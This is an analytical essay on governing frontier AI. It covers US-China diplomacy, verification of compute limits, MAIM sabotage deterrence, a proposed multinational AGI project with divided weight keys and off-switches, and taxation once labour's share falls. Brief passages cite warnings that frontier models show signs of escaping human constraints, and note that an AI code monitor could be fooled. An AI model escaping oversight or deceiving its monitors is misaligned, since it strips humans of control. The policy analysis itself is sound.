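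Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed any global regulation that might control or stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". One, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, is that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Bessent referred to "SI", short for "super intelligence", but the Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the pledge does not limit the building of superintelligence.

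Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week. The MIRI agreement would require the United States to give up its lead in AI and share control of the world's AI chips with China.

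China's official language has moved closer to MIRI's. On 16 November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication.

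The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan's *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. It opposes a single regulatory model for all countries, argues that unilateral export controls have damaged cooperation, and does not propose a halt. Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), a July commentary on the journal's website, accepts that loss of control is a real risk but rules out refusing to develop AI.

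Other Chinese officials have different fears. In September, as American researchers were warning about extinction, Beijing dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, was more concerned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) reports. That worry gives Beijing a reason to control AI at home, but not necessarily to let American inspectors into its laboratories. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and the MIRI agreement is meant to stop that kind of work.

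The Chinese view closest to MIRI's comes from Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, Zeng said it would be better to slow down slightly and make AI safe first, and called for an international body with real power to act. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. The Party was willing to print the interview, which suggests that slowing down can at least be discussed publicly in China, but the interview is not an offer to the United States.

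Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

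## Checking and enforcing an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to check for itself where the other's AI chips are, what they are computing, and what research is under way. Each would also need a way to respond to a violation.

The table below compares the main ways to check compliance. It draws mostly on two reviews, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

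| Method | What it detects | Readiness in 2026 | What it exposes | Lead time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | New chips, and the owners of most old ones | Usable if chipmakers cooperate | Who buys chips, and how many | Needs little new technology |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use | Only what is visible from above | None |
| Power records | Sites with a heavy, constant load | Usable if utilities cooperate | A site's electricity use | Depends on access to the records |
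| On-site inspection | Missing or undeclared chips and, with more access, forbidden training | Usable now | Possibly models, code and customers' data | Can start once governments admit inspectors |
| Hardware that reports its own use | What the chips compute | Mostly unbuilt or untested | Little if it is secure, a great deal if it is not | Under two years for one add-on design, by a 2024 estimate, and longer for most others |
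| Protected whistleblowers | Secret sites, secret research and false declarations | Usable now | Whatever staff know, unless the rules limit what they may report | Short, plus the cost of rewards |

### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production at any factory they could not track.

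Old chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and that 15.7 million of them can be linked to an owner. They expect that a fuller search would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, although it was looking just for large facilities.

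Satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. Below that, data centres start to look like ordinary commercial buildings. Today's frontier sites are easy to spot, and the largest has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Power records have a similar limit. By a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to visit, while between 10,000 and 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts.

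Low compute limits are hard to police because a small number of chips can exceed them and satellites might not find those chips. Running at half their top speed, 1,000 H100s would pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. Separate plans by Miotti and Aguirre set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same chips about 63 years. But a higher limit allows more dangerous models, and it could still be broken in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and 100,000 running at the same speed could reach 10²⁷ operations in under eight months. Their estimates rest on public research, so intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites.

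### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can count its chips, install cameras and return to check that none have been removed. They learn little from this about what the chips are computing. For that, they might have to see a company's models or code, which a rival government would like to steal. When inspectors can't resolve a doubt any other way, they can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off.

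On-site inspection has precedents. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets a member government request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. No government has ever requested one, so a right to inspect may be less useful in practice than it appears.

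Hardware could reduce inspectors' need to see secret information. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. In one approach, called compute accounting, the chips' owner gives inspectors a record of every job the chips have run, and the inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. Power readings then provide a rough check on whether the record leaves anything out.

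Compute accounting has to be very accurate. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm only 97% of them, the other 216,000 are enough for nearly 4 × 10²³ operations. After three such months, the unconfirmed chip-hours could hide a training run above MIRI's limit.

Hardware of this kind is not ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could take less than two years to design and test one version of a secure processor that would sit beside an existing chip and check its work. But in June 2026 Scher listed checking how chips are used among the methods that need significant research. Each government would also have to be sure that the other had not turned the monitoring device into a spying device. Some older chips might be too insecure to monitor and might have to be replaced. Replacing a million H100s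 would cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

A simpler option is to limit how much data can flow into and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a slow connection to the outside. They could still be used to answer users' questions, which takes little data, but they could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

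### Checking research

Research is harder to monitor than training because it can start with very little computing capacity. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster. Scher suggests that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. The team would then have trouble using a secret discovery in any data centre that inspectors knew about.

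An AI system could read all the code at declared laboratories and alert a human only when it found something forbidden, which would protect trade secrets. The difficulty is making sure that nobody has fooled the AI or hidden any code from it.

Whistleblowers are probably the best hope of finding an undeclared project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes anonymous channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows both the value of insiders and the danger of depending on them. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons in the 1970s, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in the programme. Western governments learned its true scale only when defectors told them,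 more than a decade later.

An AI project could employ far fewer people, and automation would reduce the number further. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI can do the research. Replacing researchers with AI systems would leave fewer people who could defect or tell their families about the project. If METR is right about how much AI already contributes at Anthropic, whistleblowers will become less useful just as secret research becomes more dangerous.

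Governments could also misuse these powers. As Scher acknowledges, they could monitor researchers' devices or search their homes to suppress political opponents or legitimate science. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk, which is another reason to start with them.

### Why a compute limit weakens

Even a limit that everyone obeys gets weaker as algorithms and data improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a limit L permits, after t years, what first needed

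L · gᵗ

operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess for g of about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The table applies these values to a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| Yearly factor g | After 1 year, the limit permits what first needed | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
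| 50 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 × 10²⁹ |

Other estimates leave the rate of algorithmic progress uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to a little under twofold a year, but the experiments were small and left out post-training.

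A limit on training compute that is easy to police at first soon becomes harder to police, because officials would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve to keep it equally strict. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 10 each year, a ban that started at 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ within three years, and 1,000 chips can pass that in 23 days.

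A treaty might slow progress in AI software. Epoch AI notes that some of the measured gains may come from methods that work better at larger scales, in which case a freeze on compute would also hold back software. Banning research into new algorithms would help too, but Patel and Han's results suggest that such a ban could miss the larger source of progress. Scher says that improvements in data could be hard to detect.

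One alternative is to limit what training achieves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it receives any further training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using it to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Companies could promise not to go below a certain loss until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. A limit on loss would not loosen as pretraining became more efficient, which is a real advantage now. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. (This is not an estimate of g, because it measures the fall in loss, not in compute.)

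But loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's loss figures in reply and notes that they do not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If that holds for other models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that scores are hard to compare between developers, partly because their models divide text into different units. Mowshowitz still considers loss a useful measure. It would probably work best alongside a compute limit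 and direct tests of capability.

### Open-weight models

Rules on training do nothing about models people have already downloaded. Anyone with enough chips can keep running an open-weight model or train it further. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a small hidden site might be enough to run one.

The greatest danger is an open-weight model that can do AI research. A group would need unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model to automate forbidden research in secret. Once a developer publishes such weights, governments can control only the chips. A treaty would therefore have to prevent the first release. It would also have to prevent theft of the weights, and Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state.

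Governments could ban the release of only the dangerous models, but nobody can yet establish the most that a model could do, especially after someone else has trained it further. The closest precedent Scher found for controlling software this way is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. The group added "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013, but China, where DeepSeek is based, is not a member.

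A ban on releasing open-weight models would have drawbacks, because outside researchers can study these models closely and countries can run them without the US government's permission. These are good reasons to allow the release of today's models, but weaker reasons to allow the release of a model that could build its own successor.

### Trade, chips and access

Once inspectors find a violation, other governments have to respond. The MIRI agreement relies mainly on export controls and sanctions. But a country that loses its supply of chips keeps the ones it has, and if g is 10, those chips will be able to do a year from now what would take ten times as many today. In a race, such a country would still fall behind rivals who were buying more, but under a treaty its rivals have stopped, so it doesn't need to keep up with anyone.

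The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten. Relaxing the restrictions might work better. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how a buyer used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China could then get more chips by accepting inspection, and would risk losing them if it broke the rules.

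Cutting a country off from foreign AI models is a weaker penalty, especially if it has its own models or can download open-weight ones. Building chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their licence would allow a stronger penalty, because an embargo would then affect chips that a country already had. It would also give whoever issued the licences enormous power over countries whose hospitals and banks ran on those chips. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce that danger but make a deadlock more likely.

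### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper assumes that governments will not wait for a treaty. It argues that no major power would let a rival build AI capable of dominating it, and that each would sabotage its rivals' projects first. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

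*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which governments threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. A government would begin by spying on its rival's projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could use cyberattacks to ruin a training run, then disrupt chip supplies, and finally bomb data centres and the power plants that serve them. If every government expects this response, none has much to gain from making such a bid. The paper recommends explaining these steps to rivals in advance, keeping AI projects vulnerable to disruption and perhaps installing off-switches under joint control. MAIM's main advantage is that it doesn't require governments to trust each other or to act through a council where the accused government has a veto.

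Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a government to act before its rival succeeds, based on intelligence that may be wrong. Suppose one of twenty large AI projects is a bid for dominance. If spies correctly identify that project 90% of the time and wrongly accuse each of the others 10% of the time, about two in three accusations will be false.

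It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Nuclear powers can recognise a missile launch, but AI improves gradually, and even in its study at Anthropic, METR could not determine precisely how much faster research had become. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, but attacking too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial product.

The risk of escalation is just as serious. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power, and the victim might mistake a cyberattack for the start of a larger assault. Sabotage might also achieve little. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so destroying one could cause a long delay, but only if the developer had no other site. Copies of the model and the researchers' knowledge would survive. The threat of sabotage also gives governments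 a reason to hide their projects, which makes inspection harder.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may well describe what frightened governments would do in a crisis. It is a poor substitute for inspection, because it works only if governments already have most of the information inspectors would give them.

A multi-sovereign variant from 2026 combines MAIM with an international organisation to try to solve these problems. Member states would move most of the world's frontier computing power to a few monitored sites in remote areas, where the organisation would supervise AI development. This would make violations easier to detect. Members would also agree on adjustable limits on capability, which would replace each government's private judgement of when to attack. The organisation would respond to a violation by restricting access to its best models, then to all advanced models, and finally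 to computing power.

Member states would also have off-switches that worked without the organisation's consent. Perhaps 30% of members, acting together, could use them to stop a project, so any twelve members in a group of forty would be enough. As a last resort, a single state could attack a site, and the site's remote location would limit casualties.

The off-switches are a clear improvement on missiles, and they would give smaller countries some power. But twelve countries might also stop a project for commercial or political reasons. Raising the threshold would make that less likely but would also make it easier for a few powerful states to protect a dangerous project. Only countries with suitable weapons could use the last resort, so the members would not be equal in a crisis.

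The variant also doesn't solve the problem of hidden chips, since the organisation can supervise only the chips it knows about. Its red lines are also unclear for countries that have not joined, because the plan is to press them into joining by announcing thresholds for intervention that are deliberately somewhat ambiguous. This brings back the danger of miscalculation during the years before the system exists. That period would end only if the United States and China placed most of their best chips under an organisation that other countries could switch off.

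## A joint international project to build it

A joint international project would build superintelligence under the shared control of several governments, which would try to stop anyone else from racing them. A ban of the kind Scher and colleagues drafted would instead delay superintelligence, possibly for decades. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published an unusually detailed plan for a joint project with Forethought. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that ran the first worldwide satellite network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents the plan as unfinished work that the group does not intend to continue.

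### Intelsat and CERN

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the country chose to share one mainly for political reasons. It was losing the space race and wanted a quick success. It also wanted to gain influence in developing countries and to prevent AT&T from running a private network. AT&T carried almost all international calls from the United States and had little reason to serve poor countries.

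Congress created COMSAT, a private company with some government-appointed directors, in 1962. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat to run a global communications satellite system. Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Members put up the capital, paid for the service and earned a return on their investment. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

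The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that it would always keep more than half. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. But if members were deadlocked for 60 days over matters such as budgets or launches, 8.5 points were enough. The Europeans could delay a launch, but they could not prevent one if the other three sided with the United States.

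The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management away from COMSAT.

CERN, the physics laboratory, is the other common model. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. In 1993 CERN gave away the software behind the World Wide Web. That openness suits physics, but an AI project that published its model weights would lose control of them. CERN is also no guide to dividing profits, because it shares research rather than selling a product. Bostrom (2025) adds in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a project with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic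 protection, would struggle to keep out spies.

Intelsat is the closer precedent, but AGI might help design better AI, and satellites had no comparable ability to improve themselves. The United States could safely give up votes in 1973 because it had already made its most important choices, such as which type of satellite to use. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the project's first few years could decide far more, and the leading country might never need its partners again. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away its later influence if its lead is growing.

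### Who would own it

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, the home of TSMC, to make China more likely to join later. Taiwan could still buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization.

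The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules, whether or not they joined. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to later members, including companies. Companies would get a share of the profits but no votes.

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he wants the project's runs to be perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. If the first programme cost $1 trillion and countries received the reserved 10% free, as the plan seems to intend, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the other founders $167 billion and later investors $256 billion. The United States would get 52% of the profit and control of most decisions in return for paying 58% of the cost.

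A country that joined later would have to buy shares and accept the project's limits on training. In return it would get votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy frontier chips. Existing members could reject an applicant even if it was willing to pay and obey the rules. A country that stayed out could still trade in AI products if it kept to the training limit and did not attack members. One that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade, so outsiders would be under heavy pressure to obey rules they had no vote on.

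These terms would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### When the United States could be blocked

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions would include which company develops the AI, what values it must follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. These would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

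The table assumes that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally.

| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | 8 | Passes | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
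| United States, five other founders, and later members with 10% | 71.4% | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and everyone except the other founders | 85% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States could pass any ordinary decision alone and veto any major one. Any four of the other founders could together block a major decision, and even one could do so if no later member made up the missing votes.

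In practice, some shares would not carry votes. If the two-thirds rule counted only shares that did, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, before the project had sold any of the 23%. That is just enough to pass a major decision alone. The same could happen later if companies bought nearly all of the 23%. Only the rule about founders would then restrain the United States, and MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule. Any government negotiating on the basis of this plan should insist on restoring it.

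The line between ordinary and major decisions matters as much as the votes. A model that does AI research inside the project could be dangerous long before its public release. The draft requires a two-thirds vote on a general policy for developing AI safely, but does not clearly require one before the project uses a new model internally.

### What the project alone could train

Nobody else in member countries could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without the project's permission. To get it, a company would have to accept oversight showing that its model would not gain the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research. The project could change the compute threshold as algorithms improved.

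Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving the joint project a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. MacAskill limits the monopoly this way because he thinks automated AI research is the most worrying capability. Companies could still build large models for other purposes. Governments would subsidise some of these, including AI for forecasting, policy advice and negotiating agreements, in the hope that better advice would help people keep up with rapid change.

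Very few companies can afford a training run of that size, so the project could audit each company several times during training or place its own supervisors there. MacAskill compares the rule to the law on financial fraud, which works even though nobody can list every kind of fraud in advance.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because fraud is usually separate from a bank's ordinary business, while a general-purpose model that writes good software will also be useful for AI research. METR has already attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. A strict rule would therefore give the project much of the work that frontier developers now do, while a loose one would let them keep automating research. Forethought also concedes that someone might further train a permitted model until it had a forbidden ability.

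### Guarding the weights from the members

The project would have to protect its models from its own members as well as from outside thieves. MacAskill's main fear is that the United States would seize everything once AGI existed. He suggests encrypting the weights and dividing the key among the nine founders, so that any six together could unlock them.

A method called Shamir's secret sharing makes this possible. The key is a number, and a computer picks a random curve, a polynomial of degree five, that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each founder gets one point on the curve. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Five points fit every possible key equally well, so they reveal nothing about it.

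This protects stored weights, but chips normally need the weights in usable form to run a model. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States, which could try to copy a model once the founders had unlocked it for use there. The plan therefore also gives every founder's leaders access to switches that would shut down the data centres. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept these switches. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The United States would find that easier to accept, but it would leave the American chips running.

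### Compared with private companies and the United Nations

The strongest safety argument for a joint project over regulated companies is that, with no close rival, it could stop for a few months at a dangerous point. But the project would first have to get ahead, and MacAskill accepts that its huge training runs could bring AGI sooner. That risk is worth taking only if the project stops when it should. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that governments might find stopping hard if they had justified the project as a way to beat China. China might also respond to the project by merging its own laboratories and trying harder to steal its model weights.

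Competition also has some safety benefits. Rival companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. If regulators can control the worst effects of racing, replacing competition with a monopoly improves safety less.

A project led by the United Nations could include China from the start, which would do more to end the race than a coalition of American allies. But it would be harder to secure, and Forethought expects stalemates in the Security Council. Because Trump rejects any international scheme to govern AI, it is also the least likely of the three to happen soon.

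A UN project would have the best claim to legitimacy. The nine founding countries of MacAskill's project have less than a tenth of the world's people but would hold two thirds of the votes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defends a small coalition partly by comparing how much each expansion multiplies the number of people represented. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens multiplies it by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This is a good argument against dictatorship, but it gives an Indian or a Nigerian no reason to accept decisions made by Americans and Germans. The better, practical argument is that the United States would probably refuse a more equal arrangement and build AGI alone.

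Bostrom thinks private companies could be more inclusive than people assume. In his plan, investors and governments anywhere could buy shares in the leading AI companies, whereas an American government project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He concedes that people in poor countries could buy very little. Bostrom's plan is more feasible than MacAskill's because it uses existing companies and property law, needs no treaty and could raise its money privately. A joint project would need a new organisation and enormous public spending. Intelsat took only two years to negotiate, but the American government controlled the rockets, whereas private companies own nearly all of today's AI chips.

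Governments could make a joint project easier to start by building it in stages. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The drawback is that private laboratories would keep racing during the early stages.

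### The danger of a single project

If superintelligence gives its owner an overwhelming advantage, whoever controls the first project to build it could control the world. In a scenario Forethought describes, the project's board decides what values its AI must follow and makes the final decision when those values are unclear. The AI then improves so fast that the project can automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board is then in effect a world government, and other people have power only if the board shares it.

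Having several competing developers makes this less likely. Forethought points out that rivals have the expertise to notice misconduct, such as someone secretly training a model to be loyal to one person. They also have to sell their best models to stay in business, which spreads the technology. A single project could keep its best models for itself, and it would probably work so closely with the government that neither could check the other. The 2024 note concludes, with high uncertainty, that merging Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good.

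MacAskill's safeguards are meant to make a joint project less dangerous than a purely American one. No single country could decide what values the AI must follow, and the draft treaty includes a suggested ban on AI that is loyal to one person or country. Other safeguards would limit the project's role. For example, it could be restricted to basic training and safety tests, and have to share its models with many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Its members could also ban it from political lobbying or investing in the media.

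The project might one day be able to ignore all these safeguards. A monopoly has no rivals to take its customers if it hides its best product, so it loses nothing by breaking its own rules unless someone can punish it. The founders' votes give them little control if the United States can seize the data centres. The off-switches and the divided key therefore matter more than the voting rules, but they are also the least certain parts of the plan. Even so, a joint project is clearly safer than an American project without these safeguards. Whether it is safer than several well-regulated companies depends on rules that Congress has yet to pass.

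*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid both a race and a monopoly. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Together they delay superintelligence until 2040. No single organisation would end up in control, but the plan depends on that deal, whereas MacAskill's project could start without one.

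MacAskill himself worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power, and expects many details of his proposal to be wrong. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, because he now thinks AI's self-improvement is more likely to be fairly gradual and companies are more likely to solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. METR's later findings at Anthropic are a reason to take the possibility of rapid self-improvement more seriously again.

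### Why the leader would join

Under the plan, the United States would give up fairly little. It would keep control of most decisions, half the computing power and more than half the profits. It would also share the cost and gain foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Its allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or close their markets to American AI. They could also build a rival, as European countries did by creating Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill concedes that such threats seem unlikely today but expects countries to act differently if they believe AGI will soon leave them powerless.

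Forethought notes that the United States might stop depending on its allies once it had enough chips or its own chip industry. MacAskill thinks a joint project is most likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, but he doubts that they will. If they come to expect one only when AGI is very close, the United States may already have the chips it needs. The allies would therefore do better to form their coalition early, as MacAskill recommends.

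The US government has shown interest only in much looser cooperation. In October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries backed an initiative to use AI to speed up science and give researchers more access to computing power, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). This is closer to CERN's work than to a joint effort to build AGI.

A leading company would have even less reason to join than a leading country. The project would own the models, and its members could give the development contract to a competitor. The company could buy shares, but they would carry no votes. Bostrom expects AI companies to prefer running their own projects to working as contractors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, but this applies only if OpenAI is behind. A company in the lead would probably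 join only if the law required it or if its leaders had become frightened of what they were building.

OpenAI now wants limits on superintelligence that would leave the laboratories separate. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that on 30 November Altman and Brockman asked all frontier developers to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

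## Taxing an economy run by AI

As AI reduces labour's share of national income, taxes on wages will raise less revenue relative to the size of the economy. A 30% tax on wages raises 18% of national income when workers receive 60% of that income, but only 3% when they receive 10%. The tax could still raise as much as before if the economy grew to six times its size, but people who had lost their wages would need far more help than they do now.

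Raising the rate does not solve the problem for long. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε · (1 − α))

Here 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. The table uses an ε of 0.5, so a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%.

| Labour share | Share of output that a 30% tax raises | Rate that raises the most | Most it can raise |
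|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 9% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 3% | 95% | 9.5% |

A 30% tax on wages raises 18% of output when labour's share of output is 60%. If that share falls to 10%, even a 95% tax raises only 9.5% of output.

### Why consumption taxes take over

Korinek and Lockwood divide the transition into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the economy's output. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of that output for purposes other than human consumption.

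People in the model differ in their skills and in the wealth they start with. The government can tax wages at a rate τL, spending at τC and the return on capital at τK, and it pays everyone the same amount, T. Each person's budget for the year is

(1 + τC) · c + k′ = (1 − τL) · w + k + (1 − τK) · r · k + T

where c is spending before tax, w is wages, k is wealth at the start of the year, r is the return on it, and k′ is the wealth left for next year.

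As wages shrink, the government has to choose between taxing the return on capital and taxing spending. A tax on the return penalises people for waiting to spend. Without tax, $100 saved for 30 years at 5% grows to $432. A 40% tax on the return lowers the rate to 3% and the final sum to $243, a loss of 44%, while someone who spends the $100 immediately pays nothing. A constant consumption tax takes the same proportion whenever people spend, so it doesn't discourage saving. If its rate is τC, it works like a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on existing wealth, both at the rate τC / (1 + τC). A 25% consumption tax, for example, takes a fifth of each.

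Taxes in the United States come to about 25% of national output. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax could raise all of this revenue at a rate of 37.5%, compared with about 31% for a flat income tax.

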